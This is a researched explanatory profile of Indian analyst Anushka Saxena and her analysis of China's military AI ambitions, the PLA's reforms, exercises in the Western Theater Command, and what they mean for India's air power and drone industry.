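# Anushka Saxena on China's Military AI and AI Governance

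## Saxena's career, publications and sources

Anushka Saxena is a researcher at the Takshashila Institution, a public policy think tank in Bengaluru, India, and writes mainly about the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. As of December 2026, she is an Associate Fellow in the institution's Geostrategy Programme and a doctoral scholar in geopolitics and international relations at the Manipal Academy of Higher Education. She also curates "Eye on China", a weekly newsletter. Takshashila's current staff page, *Anushka Saxena*, lists her research subjects as the PLA and its reforms, relations between China and Taiwan, and India's foreign policy. AI is not listed, but she covers it in her work on the PLA, which is preparing for what it calls intelligentized warfare, in which AI-enabled weapons and decision aids take over much of the fighting.

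### Education and posts

Saxena earned a bachelor's degree in history from Lady Shri Ram College for Women, University of Delhi, in 2021 and a master's in international relations from O.P. Jindal Global University in 2023. She has also worked with the Observer Research Foundation, the Centre for Social and Economic Progress and the Institute of Chinese Studies. An early contributor page at ORCA, an Indian research group on China, lists her as a research intern at the Institute of Chinese Studies.

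Saxena appears under several job titles because older pages remain online. In May 2024 she signed *Assessing Operations and 'Jointness' in the PLA Western Theater Command* (Saxena 2024) as a China Studies Research Analyst in Takshashila's Indo-Pacific Studies Programme. An older Takshashila profile and a Takshashila faculty page, both undated, list her as a "Staff Research Analyst" in the same programme. That title also appears in Takshashila's *Anushka Saxena quoted in the Indian Express*, a note on her comments about the fall of Miao Hua, the admiral in charge of the PLA's political work, whom the defence ministry suspended in November 2024. By May 2026 the byline on *'Hellish Difficulty'*, a column for the broadcaster NDTV, placed her in the Geostrategy Programme, so she moved between late 2024 and spring 2026. In autumn 2026 the newsletter index Reletter still gave her old title on its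 page for *Eye on China*.

Takshashila describes itself as independent, non-partisan and non-profit, and says it aims to influence policy. It also teaches public policy, which is why Saxena has a faculty page. Some of her colleagues write about AI more directly. Bharath Reddy and Pranay Kotasthane published a paper on AI geopolitics in October 2026, and Adya Madhavan has written a paper on arms control for lethal autonomous weapons in Takshashila's series. Saxena covers the Chinese military, and this division of labour probably explains some of the gaps in her writing on AI.

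### Publications

Saxena's longest works are her Takshashila "discussion documents", which run to dozens of pages and carry full references. The two most relevant here are *China’s Approach to Military Unmanned Aerial Vehicles and Drone Autonomy* and a study of the Western Theater Command, the PLA's joint command for operations towards India. The first, a slide deck of more than 70 pages published on 28 September 2023, is her most extended treatment of military AI. It covers Chinese drone policy, the drones in service and the degree of autonomy their makers advertise. The second, which Takshashila dates to 16 May 2024, touches on AI only in places. A further paper, "Traffic in the Air: Drones in Modern Warfare", appeared in October 2024.

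One piece, "The Quest for Supremacy and Sagacity in AI," is entirely about AI. It reviews *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre's book on AI and national power.

 The review is also on Takshashila's *Research* list, beside papers on Taiwan, the India–China border, space policy and critical technologies.

Most of Saxena's output is shorter writing. Takshashila's staff page has 28 of her recent blog posts. Nineteen are tagged for defence or the PLA and none for AI, but tags are a rough guide, and titles such as "A 'New Era' of Smart Logistics" and "Tech By Theater" suggest that some posts cover technology under other labels. Her newspaper columns also rarely deal with AI. An older Takshashila *Commentary* page lists 20 entries under her name, including five on Taiwan and three on upheaval in the PLA's leadership. The closest to AI is an article on anti-submarine warfare that mentions an uncrewed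 Chinese vessel reportedly able to hunt submarines on its own. NDTV ran eight of her columns between April 2024 and May 2026, two of them co-written with Takshashila's Manoj Kewalramani. One is about a new ship-launched drone, the GJ-21, and the others are about arms exports, Pakistan, Iran, Venezuela and great-power diplomacy.

Saxena's most recent work follows this pattern. In October and November 2026, Saxena wrote about the Indian defence industry, Xi Jinping's concentration of power and the continuing "rectification" of the Chinese military.

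"Eye on China" began around 2020, while Saxena was still an undergraduate, and had reached 214 issues by autumn 2026. It is free, and its editors describe it on Newsletterly's *Eye on China* page as news and analysis "from an Indian interests perspective". Issues from September 2026 cover the BRICS summit in New Delhi and Xi's visit to the United States. The newsletter covers military technology when there is news of it. Saxena also appears on podcasts, including Takshashila's "All This Policy", where she and colleagues discussed China's treatment of foreign firms in 2023.

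### The army Saxena studies

The PLA answers to the Chinese Communist Party, which controls it through the Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi. Chandramohan (2026), in *China's Military Purges*, cites the traditional principle that the party controls the gun. In January 2026 Xi's leadership removed two of the PLA's most senior officers: Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the commission, and Liu Zhenli, the head of its Joint Staff Department. According to *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026), the official newspapers accused them of corruption and of undermining the chairman's authority over the commission.

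Xi began reorganising the PLA in 2015. In a 2025 essay for Carnegie India, Suyash Desai grouped the changes into four areas: political control, civil–military fusion, nuclear posture and training. Saxena's research focuses on how the reforms changed command and training.

Before the reforms, the PLA divided China into military regions. As Saxena explains in the 2024 study, a region's commander could not organise joint training that gave each service equal weight. In wartime, the General Staff Department in Beijing would have supplied ad hoc commanders, bypassing the region's service chiefs. Five theater commands replaced the regions in early 2016. Each has its own operational direction and trains army, air and missile units together for the missions it expects to face there. In *‘Integration’ in the PLA Western Theater Command*, written for Life of Soldiers, Saxena describes the aim as a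 force that can win short, intense, local wars.

The reforms also divided responsibility between theater commanders, who direct operations and oversee combat readiness, and the headquarters of the Army, Air Force and Rocket Force, which organise, equip and train the units. The PLA calls the headquarters' work "construction". Both the commanders and the headquarters report to the Central Military Commission. Under this arrangement, a brigade receives a new drone through its service headquarters, and the theater commander decides how to use it in an operation.

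Some specialised forces sit outside both lines and report directly to the commission. In April 2024 the commission split the eight-year-old Strategic Support Force into an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Information Support Force, which runs the military's networks and data links. Saxena wrote about the change for Nikkei Asia, and Takshashila's summary of her column connects the change to Xi's view of information as central to modern war. AI tools that combine reports from several services would depend on those data links.

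### Reading official Chinese sources

Saxena relies mainly on Chinese state and military publications. More than 30 of the 57 notes in the 2024 study cite Chinese official or state-run outlets: *PLA Daily* (the Central Military Commission's newspaper), the defence ministry's website, Xinhua, state television and *Global Times*. Most of the rest cite American, Japanese, Taiwanese and Indian research. She asks what India should make of this material.

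*Drone Deployment & Data Defence*, a newsletter issue from autumn 2023, is a small example of Saxena's method. In it, she examined draft Chinese rules that would relax controls on sending data abroad. The draft excluded "important data" from the relaxation without defining the term, so she took a definition from an earlier regulation. She then examined each exception, including one for firms that expect to send abroad the personal information of fewer than 10,000 people in a year. She concluded that foreign firms would find the rules less generous than they looked, because other security laws still applied and the authorities could declare more kinds of data important. Her argument relies on comparing official texts, which an outsider can do without contacts in Beijing.

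Military newspapers are useful sources, but they need more careful reading. According to *China military watch* in The Strategist, the party develops a theory of warfare, the Central Military Commission turns it into strategic principles, and the commission and the Academy of Military Sciences then work out operational concepts and doctrine. Articles in the military press feed into that last stage, so they can show which problems officers have been told to work on, and in what vocabulary, before any finished doctrine appears. An individual article may still be only its author's opinion.

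They also contain admissions of failure. Small Wars Journal discusses the "Five Incapables", an official slogan about officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Saxena found that reports of Western Theater Command exercises describe both successes and failures. Such admissions are more informative than praise, since the PLA gains little prestige from them, but they are not neutral. Small Wars Journal notes that the diagnosis often comes from political leaders, who have their own reasons for telling officers that they fall short.

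These sources cannot establish fielded capability, such as how many units have a system, whether it works under jamming, and how often it fails. During the 2026 war in Iran, *PLA Daily* ran a commentary calling for faster adoption of AI, which Liu reported for the South China Morning Post in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*. The commentary is good evidence that adopting AI is a priority but weak evidence of capability, and its call to speed up may even mean that its writers thought progress was too slow.

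Kania (2020) found it hard to evaluate how sophisticated China's new AI weapons were and looked for indicators of progress instead. The technology has changed a great deal since then, but the difficulty remains. In January 2026, the Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* still described a gap between what the PLA had demonstrated and what people expected of its AI.

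The outlet also affects how far a report can be trusted. Much of the 2024 study's information on new equipment comes from the English-language *Global Times*, whose foreign readers include the people China wants to deter. Many of the exercise reports come from Chinese-language outlets, whose audience includes soldiers. A claim about a new rocket launcher and a complaint about muddled commands therefore deserve different degrees of trust, even when both come from the Chinese state.

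Outside evidence can settle some of these points. In the 2023 drone document, Saxena used flight paths published by Taiwan's defence ministry to show that the PLA was flying reconnaissance drones around the island. The flight paths confirm that the drones were in service, but not how much of the flying or later analysis their software did without a human operator.

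## How Saxena reads Chinese military writing on AI

Chinese officers have their own vocabulary for military AI, and Saxena explained its main terms in her 2024 study of the Western Theater Command before turning to the exercises. The PLA divides its modernisation into mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. Saxena names mechanization without defining it. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines it as the adoption of advanced machinery and equipment.

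### Weapons, people and rules

Saxena's account of informatized warfare relied on a December 2019 *PLA Daily* commentary, which described it as a contest between whole systems. Information technology is the "adhesive force" that turns separate services and platforms into one fighting system. For example, a ship's radar and a missile battery on shore are separate assets until a data link lets the battery fire at what the radar has found. Saxena expects such a force to win because it can draw on intelligence from space, underwater vehicles and the ground, and can attack through the electromagnetic spectrum as well as with explosives.

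Intelligentized warfare adds AI to this. China's 2019 defence white paper placed it "on the horizon", and Saxena describes it as an interplay of "intelligent weapons and intelligent forces". Intelligent weapons use AI, and intelligent forces are the personnel who support those weapons' decisions while taking little action themselves. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which software supports an officer's decisions. Saxena also includes a change in tactics, with less reliance on firepower and troop movement and more on unmanned systems and cognition.

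The PLA would shift control from humans to machines in three stages, which Saxena took from a January 2021 people.cn commentary by Zhao Xiaokang and Zhang Wei. At first, humans lead and unmanned systems support them. Then the two swap roles. Finally, humans only set the rules and the machines act alone.

An invented example of a coastal drone patrol, which does not describe any Chinese unit, can illustrate the difference. Suppose the patrol has to watch a stretch of sea for hostile boats. While humans lead, an operator flies one drone, and software steadies it and marks shapes in the video. The operator checks a marked shape, recognises a fishing boat with a broken radio, and leaves it alone. Once the unmanned systems lead, software plans the routes of six drones, picks out the boats that need a closer look and proposes what to do about each. The operator watches six feeds and steps in when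 something looks wrong, so if the software classes the fishing boat as hostile, the boat is safe only if the operator notices in time. In the final stage, the machines apply rules that officers set beforehand on which area to patrol, what counts as hostile and when a drone may jam or fire. Nobody watches the feeds, so nobody can correct the error if the officers forgot to allow for fishing boats with broken radios.

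Humans therefore exercise their judgement when they write the rules, perhaps weeks before the encounter and far from the sea, rather than during the encounter itself. This appeals to militaries because drones that already carry their rules could continue a patrol if the radio link were jammed, whereas jamming would end a patrol flown remotely by a human.

Saxena presents the three stages as those of intelligentization, but they come from a single newspaper commentary. In 2024 CSET found that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and that its definitions of the term remained "purposefully vague". Under China's 14th Five-Year Plan, the military was to speed up the "integrated development" of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization, which suggests that the PLA expects to work on all three at once. The stages are better read as one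 influential way of talking about the future than as a timetable.

### Why the networks come first

Saxena first wrote about the PLA's networks in a May 2024 Nikkei Asia column on the break-up of the Strategic Support Force. In *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025), she discussed the break-up at length and offered three possible reasons for it.

Her first reason is doctrinal. The Aerospace, Cyberspace and Information Support Forces cover intelligence, technical reconnaissance, electronic countermeasures, cyber operations and psychological warfare, and placing them directly under the Central Military Commission brings the PLA closer to its informatized and intelligentized goals. Her second reason is that the old force had failed. The PLA created it to bring together space, cyber and information specialists who had worked in separate departments and shared almost nothing,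 and Saxena thinks it developed the same problem. Wuthnow (2024), in *China's New Info Warriors*, similarly described Xi as having to undo part of his own creation. Her third reason is corruption. The force's former commander, Ju Qiansheng, had disappeared from public view, and the new arrangement removes his layer of command. This is the most speculative of the three reasons, since Saxena notes that there was no official confirmation about Ju.

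Saxena thinks splitting one force into three could improve information sharing because one of the three, the Information Support Force, is meant to connect all the services. She calls it wholly new, whereas the other two grew out of existing departments. Chinese writers complain of "vertical silos" and of "pepper-sprinkling investments", meaning money scattered over many small systems that do not work together. The Information Support Force is supposed to replace these systems with common ones. Saxena accepts that new silos could form inside the Cyberspace Force, which protects the resulting network.

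AI-assisted command depends on this work. A program that recommends a target needs reports from several services, in formats it can read and in time for the commander to act. It must recognize when an air force radar track and a navy sighting refer to the same ship. The commander's order must then reach a unit that may belong to yet another service. If any of these links fails, a better model will not help, because it will be working from incomplete or outdated information. In the 2024 study, Saxena treated a "seamlessly linked" military information system as a condition of joint operations because everyone needs a common view of the battlefield.

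The dependence is weaker for a single weapon. A drone that recognises targets with its own camera and processor can work without a theater-wide network, as in the final stage of the coastal patrol. So the PLA could field fairly autonomous weapons while its command systems still exchanged data poorly.

Saxena supports the case for networks with the claim that commanders spent 85 per cent of their time processing information and 15 per cent making decisions under manual command, and that networked command systems reversed the proportions. She attributes this to "empirical studies", but her reference is to a magazine article published ten days after the Information Support Force was created. Such an exact reversal looks more like a slogan than a measurement, though it does show what Chinese advocates of the new force hoped to gain.

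Better evidence comes from the exercises that Saxena collected in *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation*. After training in 2024, an Information Support Force brigade asked the units it had supported for feedback. Some said that its support had "not been precise enough" and that it did not always deal with faults in time. The brigade had supported units from the rear, but it then sent small "network information detachments" forward with them in 2025, backed by specialists behind the lines. The detachments used drones to extend signal coverage and portable equipment to pass on the battlefield situation. State television reported all this as a success, but the complaints are more useful as evidence, and they concern reliable communications, which is a more basic problem than AI.

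The force's new engineering university in Wuhan has similar priorities. Its ten undergraduate majors include communications, data links, the electromagnetic spectrum, information security and software. Only one, Intelligent Vision Engineering, has an AI technique in its name, although the university also offers majors in data science and command systems.

Saxena's method works less well when she has only a slogan to interpret. At the parade of 3 September 2025, the Information Support Force displayed "digital intelligence empowerment" vehicles. To interpret the phrase, she used an article in *Qiushi*, the party's theoretical journal, about a Hongqi car factory where machines diagnose their own faults and production adjusts itself. She concluded that the phrase means using machine learning to make a process as autonomous as possible, with experts stepping in when necessary, and that it suggested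 human–machine teaming is central to all the PLA's work. The article is reasonable evidence for how officials use the phrase in industry, but very thin evidence for what is inside the vehicles. Saxena grants in her conclusion that public information on the new forces "remains shallow".

A more careful reading appears in a post on military warehouses by the Takshashila Institution (2026). It is probably the one Saxena's staff page lists as "A 'New Era' of Smart Logistics", since the subject and the phrase match. A brigade of the 82nd Group Army, in the Central Theater Command, had given every item in its warehouse an electronic code. When an order for spare parts arrived during an exercise, a sergeant looked up their location on a computer. Scanners record what enters and leaves, the system warns when stocks run low, and soldiers can look up repair advice compiled with the manufacturers.

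*PLA Daily* compared the system to a "smart steward". The post's author noticed that this was only a comparison and that the brigade was not using AI to manage its warehouse. In the PLA's vocabulary, the warehouse is informatized, with codes, scanners and a database, but not yet intelligentized. The author still took the phrase as a hint that the PLA wants software that predicts demand and helps decide what to send. Such predictions would rely on records of what a brigade has used, so the simpler system has to come first here too.

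AI-run supply would also be a tempting target. The Strategist's *Good in principle, but China’s new military AI logistics are themselves targets* (2026) argues that it depends on uninterrupted data, which an enemy can jam or corrupt.

### Articles and purchases

Saxena works from selected articles, so a wider sample is a useful check. Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, examined all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) found that 132 of them, more than a third, mentioned intelligentization or military AI. Forty articles discussed AI in military decision-making, 27 discussed unmanned weapons, 10 discussed battlefield awareness, and 14 discussed "cognitive domain operations", which aim to change what people believe and feel.

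Takagi also found writers who expected command to pass to machines in phases. First, a commander asks a language model about past wars that resemble the present one. Later, the commander gives general guidance and the model drafts the reconnaissance plan, the firing plan or the entire operation. Finally, AI runs the process from planning to combat. Saxena's stages, which come from another commentary, mainly concern who acts rather than who plans, but the human role shrinks in much the same way. Her reading of the vocabulary and of the expected shift from humans to machines therefore holds up well.

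The wider sample also contains many doubts that her 2024 definitions leave out. Some *PLA Daily* writers pointed out that machine learning needs large amounts of labelled data, but intercepted signals and reconnaissance images are unlabelled, and the enemy tries to falsify them. Another objection was that a language model could give only random answers about military matters outside its training data. Others feared that unmanned weapons would escape control or start a war by accident, and some wanted to keep a human in the loop, which would rule out the final stage in Saxena's scheme. Takagi concluded that the PLA knows these dangers well but continues because it hopes to design a new kind of war rather than respond to one designed by others. The articles are from 2023, when ChatGPT was new, so their complaints about particular models are more dated than their worries about bad data.

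A newer review by RAND, an American research organisation, covered more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers, as well as statements by senior officers. The reviewers found plans to use AI to combine information across domains and improve data transmission, which fits Saxena's emphasis on networks. Logistics appeared often in the official media, so the 82nd Group Army's warehouse was not an unusual subject.

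The evidence so far is all writing, but procurement records show what PLA units try to buy. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and examined those on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. Many were for software to combine data from different sensors. One unit wanted a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Other requests were for ways to move data between networks, and the researchers call network management for multiple autonomous platforms a key enabler of future AI applications. This is the strongest outside support for Saxena's view that networks come first, because the units are telling potential suppliers what they lack.

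According to Probasco and colleagues, the requests also show that the PLA sees decision aids as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. Saxena doubts that technology can do this. She notes that submariners often struggle with the complex radar and targeting systems they already have, and that the Information Support Force cannot lend an expert to every unit in wartime. If she is right, the officers who most need a decision aid may also be the least able to notice its errors.

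Purchase requests show that much of the PLA's demand for AI is for guarding, translating and watching people, which a reader of theoretical articles about unmanned battles would hardly guess. PLA units asked for cameras to guard their bases, in one case more than 1,000 of them. They also wanted software to search phones for signs of gambling and help translating Ukrainian documents. One request, for a library of faces and voices for making deepfakes, lists the functions the software should have, while the articles on cognitive operations describe such deception in general terms.

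Most of the budgets in the records were small and many deadlines fell within three to six months, so Probasco and colleagues think that many of the purchases were experiments. They excluded classified documents and left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles for later work, so the study cannot establish how far the PLA has moved towards unmanned-led combat. A request also does not show that anyone delivered a working product. A separate CSET dataset covers 2,857 AI-related contract awards from the same two years and names 1,560 winning organisations. Awards are better evidence of delivery than requests, but they do not show that soldiers use the systems.

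In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of PLA procurement documents from the preceding six months that asked for tools based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That is a tiny number for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Private firms won most of the contracts. One of the largest went to 100 Trust, a Shanxi company whose computers run mainly on Huawei processors. The warehouse post describes a similar use of commercial suppliers on a small scale, where a brigade and its manufacturers wrote the repair manual together.

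Military researchers disagree about how useful the models are. Some at the National University of Defense Technology favour DeepSeek because it needs less computing power, which would let a drone or a forward post run it even after losing its connection. Experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy replied that DeepSeek's R1 model was too large for small autonomous platforms, and that a variant better suited to the field sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Cheung and Lau also report that evaluators complained of small test samples and of results they could not reproduce when the network was under strain. These arguments are better evidence of readiness than the general commentaries, because the engineers discuss particular models and how they failed.

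Saxena has since become more critical of the pace. In October 2025 she wrote that the new forces were bringing the PLA closer to informatization and intelligentization. In August 2026, a year before the PLA's centenary, she listed three unresolved problems in an NDTV column, *China's PLA Is Entering A Dangerous New Phase* (Saxena, 2026). They were the slow speed of "intelligentisation", graft and "official airs", and an inability to put quality before quantity. The small, short contracts of 2023 and 2024 are consistent with slow progress, but they would look much the same if the PLA were buying its most important systems in secret.

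## Evidence from the Western Theater Command and what it means for India

The Western Theater Command (WTC) is a good place to look for military AI in use. Its territory includes the deserts of Xinjiang and the Tibetan plateau, where thin air, snow and poor roads give commanders strong reasons to send machines instead of soldiers. In the May 2024 study, Saxena examined how well the command's army, air and missile units could fight together, and what India should learn from the findings.

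Saxena covers combat readiness, altitude training, staff skills, transport and air power. She leaves out procurement, except for examples, and most individual doctrines, such as the requirements for armour and artillery. She also leaves out the People's Armed Police, which helps keep snowbound roads open. These exclusions limit the study's evidence about AI. Saxena describes equipment that appeared in exercise reports and press announcements, but she seldom says how much of it the command bought and doesn't say what the PLA required its software to do.

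### How the exercises work

Saxena pieced together the usual format of an exercise from many reports. The commander announces the mission and the units take up their positions. Partway through, the organisers introduce a surprise, which is the most informative part because a unit can rehearse the rest. Assessors then pass or fail the unit on whether headquarters relayed emergency orders in time, whether the troops carried out their tasks, and whether some officers could take on work outside their specialism.

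In August 2018 an anti-aircraft artillery unit from the Xinjiang Military District held a live-fire exercise in the Tianshan mountains. The troops first scouted the airspace, set up communications and opened fire as soon as they reached their positions. Simulated enemy aircraft then attacked the guns, climbing at random and switching between low and medium altitude. Ground commanders had to decide quickly what to shoot at and when. The damage assessment found many of the positions "in flames", which Saxena read as a failure of the surprise test.

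A few months earlier, inspectors had watched an air force brigade whose soldiers did well in formation. But individual soldiers picked at random gave unclear commands and did not understand the principles behind what they were doing. In response, the command inspected headquarters officers first, then company and platoon leaders, to keep poor instructors from passing on their habits.

Both cases are now eight years old, and one failed exercise is a small sample, but they agree with other research. Harvard's Belfer Center found that Chinese pilots in unscripted exercises relied heavily on ground controllers, who often could not keep up with the fight. That finding also rests partly on what the PLA chose to disclose, but it points to the same difficulty acting without a script.

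Later reports describe an organisational remedy in which battalions from an army air defence brigade had, by 2021, begun to work within the chain of command of an air force base. The air force contributed experience with long-range targets, the army contributed experience with low-flying ones, and a shared network was supposed to pass warnings between them without delay. This arrangement fits the PLA's definition of informatization and does not require AI.

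### Remote control, automation and AI

Saxena's technology cases are easier to judge when sorted by who makes the decisions. A person flies a remotely operated system and chooses its targets. An automated system carries out a defined task, such as calculating where to aim. An AI-enabled system does something closer to judgement, such as recognising a target or planning a route in conditions that weren't specified in advance. The last two categories can be hard to tell apart, because a tracking system may or may not use machine learning.

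| Case | What people do | What the equipment does | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GJ-2 strike drone | Pilot it from the ground | Searches for and attacks several targets in one sortie | Remotely operated |
| Supply drones, November 2020 | Judge terrain, wind and temperature | Carry food, water and medicine | Remotely operated |
| Type 99A tank | Crew the tank | Calculates firing data, aims, tracks and shares what it finds | Automated and networked |
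| FH-95 drone | Not reported | Jams signals and carries out armed reconnaissance | Uncrewed, autonomy unknown |
| Joint command centre | Plan, simulate battles and advise commanders | Supplies data and simulations | Networked, AI unknown |

The clearest example is the GJ-2, a drone that an air force unit tested in the Xinjiang desert using remote operators. Saxena dates the report of this test to August 2023 but cites a *Global Times* article from September 2022. She adds that success in such operations still depended on how well the operators could handle a drone across different terrain, altitudes and weather.

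Operators mattered just as much in the supply drill. The PLA Army's logistics department and the Tibet Military District assumed that enemy fire had blocked the road to a mountain base, and used nine drones to send supplies instead. In 2024, Saxena described the drill as a success and credited the operators' decisive judgement. But in the 2023 drone document, she had written that altitude and bad weather destabilised the drones, and that the operators said afterwards that they needed to judge the conditions more fully. The drones did not adapt to the wind on their own in either account. The earlier account is more useful to an Indian planner because it identifies what went wrong.

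The Type 99A tank comes closer to AI. The Xinjiang district's combined-arms divisions, which bring tanks, artillery and infantry together, received it in February 2021. It calculates firing parameters and aims automatically, and it sends enemy positions, distances and terrain data to other tanks. Saxena accurately calls it an "informatized" tank. It is too heavy to move easily over much of Xinjiang's rough ground, so the army would use the lighter Type 15 more there.

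The command centre, which *PLA Daily* called the "smartest brain" in 2022, has the name most suggestive of AI but perhaps uses the least of it. According to Saxena, it works like a think tank that plays out battles in advance. Its staff come from all four services. Most are 35 or younger, and many won science prizes as students. The "brain", as she describes it, is mainly this group of clever officers. They may use AI in their simulations, but nothing in her account establishes that they do.

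The evidence on the FH-95 is thinner. Saxena writes that the PLA inducted a new variant in July 2022 and that the Xinjiang district was the first to try it. According to the headline of the *Global Times* article she cites, the drone passed a performance test, which comes before entering service. She does not report whether this jamming drone follows a fixed programme or chooses which signals to attack.

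None of the five cases is clear evidence of AI in use. Saxena ended the study by predicting a joint force able to fight "under conditions of intelligentization". In the shorter version for Life of Soldiers, the same sentence has "informatisation" instead, and her evidence supports that word better.

Newer exercises involve more robots. *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* (Younten, 2026) collects Chinese reports of four-legged robots in all the WTC's main army formations. In July 2025, soldiers used a robot dog, a drone and an electro-optical sensor to scout mock enemy barracks at 5,300 metres. In a single drill that December, at more than 4,300 metres, robot dogs scouted, cleared mines, attacked with mounted weapons and carried medical supplies. India deployed about 100 robot dogs on its high-altitude borders in 2024, mostly for surveillance and transport.

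Younten's conclusion that the robots are now standing doctrine goes further than the evidence, which consists of nine entries over two years, one of them a press report of plans. The only entry for the 77th Group Army is a single drill. The robots' batteries reportedly last less than five hours, and many line units lack the skill or confidence to use them. Younten also describes the army's approach as augmentation, with robots supporting human-controlled platforms. By 2026, the command was trying out many more unmanned systems than Saxena found in 2024, but humans still appeared to make most of the decisions.

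### The balance in the air

Saxena called air dominance the Chinese command's biggest challenge. She compared 250 Indian fighters with 157 Chinese ones "as of 2020". China had more drones, with over 50 against India's four Herons, Israeli reconnaissance drones that India had deployed since 2021.

The fighter figures are older than they look, since they come from a Belfer Center brief that describes the forces of January 2018. The brief lists 270 Indian fighters, not 250, along with 68 ground-attack aircraft. The drone comparison is uneven because the Chinese figure covers a whole theater, while the source for India's four Herons is a news report about one delivery to the Indian Army in Ladakh. China probably did have a lead in drones, but this ratio exaggerates it.

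Recent reports make the Chinese side look stronger. According to Akila News' *સરહદ નજીક ડ્રેગનની હવાઈ હલચલ તેજ* (2026), satellite images from November 2026 showed more than 300 Chinese military aircraft at 11 bases near India. This total includes H-6 bombers, radar aircraft and tankers as well as J-20 stealth fighters, so it cannot be compared with the old count of 157 fighters. The outlet linked the aircraft to an exercise called Red Sword, and many may leave when it ends. Observers in The Star's *What does China’s massive warplane build-up say about its combat readiness?* (2026) thought the PLA might be testing its logistics and command. Even a temporary build-up matters, because a count of the aircraft normally based in the west omits those China can bring in from elsewhere.

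India's fighter fleet has meanwhile shrunk with the retirement of its MiG-21s. Life of Soldiers' *Indian Air Power 2030* (2026) puts the air force at 29 to 31 fighter squadrons, against a requirement of 42 for a war with both China and Pakistan. These are national totals, and India could not move every squadron to the Chinese border without exposing its border with Pakistan.

Both countries have also built airbases closer to the border. NDTV's *6 Airbases, 1 Big Move* identifies Chinese airbases at Tingri, Lhunze and Burang, which a retired Indian air marshal placed 25 to 150 kilometres from the Line of Actual Control (LAC), the disputed de facto border. India's new base at Nyoma, in eastern Ladakh, opened in November 2025. *What IAF's Gajraj landing at Nyoma, the border with China, means* (Rana, 2026) reports that the Indian Air Force landed a heavy Il-76 transport there a year later.

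The best argument against an overwhelming Chinese advantage starts with the altitude of China's air bases. Thin air reduces lift and engine thrust, so aircraft taking off from high runways must carry less fuel or fewer weapons. The Belfer Center estimated that Chinese fighters in Tibet and Xinjiang could carry about half their design load. Most Indian fighters would take off from lower bases with full loads. India also had more airfields in the region. The Belfer Center's brief cites a former air force official who calculated that closing one of them for a day would take 220 ballistic missiles. Attacking three would use up China's stock of 1,000 to 1,200 shorter-range missiles in less than two days.

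Business Standard's *PLA Air Force constrained by Tibetan plateau* (2026) reports that India's air chief, A P Singh, made the same argument about altitude in October 2026. Singh has an obvious interest in sounding confident, but the physics has not changed. However, China is now better able to work around it. A fighter can take off light and refuel in the air, an option the Belfer Center discounted because China had only 15 suitable tankers in 2017. The aircraft reported near India in November 2026 included YY-20s, a newer tanker. The missile calculation also depends on an old estimate of China's stock.

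The argument also concerns a war, but much of the rivalry at the border falls short of war. Since 2018 the WTC has built concealed command posts in the Kunlun mountains at more than 4,000 metres. Saxena writes that some of these positions now restrict Indian access to patrol points, and cites a report that India had lost access to 26 of the 65 in eastern Ladakh. India could keep its advantage in the air and still lose access to territory this way.

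### Warnings and recommendations

Saxena's advice to India is more often a warning than a plan. The 2024 study ends by advising India to keep watching the WTC and work to counter it, but does not explain how. A month later, Saxena (2024) was more specific in *How to become combat-ready*, an article for the Indian Express. She argued that the PLA was "many steps ahead" of India in joint command. India was still planning its own integrated theatre commands and had no deadline for them. She recommended a concrete timeline and a larger "non-lapsable" modernisation fund, which would let the armed forces keep money they did not spend within the year.

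Neither proposal concerns AI, but both follow from her evidence, because the failures she found were in command and training. The evidence also suggests that a deadline would not be enough, since the WTC was already two and a half years old when the gunners in the Tianshan mountains failed their test.

India's drone problem is partly industrial. In 2023 Saxena noted that India had banned Chinese military drones and components after officials and industry sources raised concerns that Chinese cameras, radios and software could compromise Indian intelligence gathering. *One Year On, Should India Revisit its Drone Components Ban?*, which she wrote with Satya S. Sahu for The Quint, examines the drawbacks of that ban. In June 2024 the defence ministry warned manufacturers, including Dhaksha Unmanned Systems and Garuda Aerospace, against using Chinese parts. It then suspended an order for 200 drones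 from Dhaksha while it investigated. Yet China had produced more than 70 per cent of the materials crucial to India's drone assembly lines, according to Saxena and Sahu.

This dependence extends to the parts that an autonomous drone would need most. Outlook Business' *India's Drone Dream Still Flies on Foreign Parts* reports that some start-ups assemble flight controllers in India but get the chips and circuit boards from China or Taiwan. Cameras account for 60 to 70 per cent of a drone's cost, and India imports almost all of them. A strict ban protects Indian drones from tampering but makes it harder to build enough of them, at least until Indian firms can supply the parts.

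In her NDTV column of May 2026, Saxena discussed the GJ-21, a stealth combat drone that China is testing for use from ships. It is the naval version of the GJ-11. A ship's deck is too short for an ordinary take-off, so a catapult launches the drone, and wires stop it when it lands. Saxena put its cost at a little over $30 million, compared with up to $80 million for a J-35 stealth fighter, and its reported combat radius at up to 1,500 kilometres. A Chinese analyst thought the assault ship *Sichuan* could carry as many as 19 on deck.

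The land-based GJ-11 is the more immediate concern for India. Satellite images showed it in 2025 at Shigatse in Tibet, at an altitude of 3,800 metres and roughly 155 kilometres from the LAC. Saxena took this to mean that the type was already in service with the WTC, though a visit to a base is weaker evidence than a permanent unit. She cautioned that China still had trouble with AI-enabled control and with engines, and that its personnel did not adapt consistently to new equipment. The trouble with AI-enabled control matters for the drone's possible role as a "loyal wingman", flying beside a crewed fighter and supporting it. Saxena again gave a warning without a recommendation, concluding that India should watch such drones "keenly".

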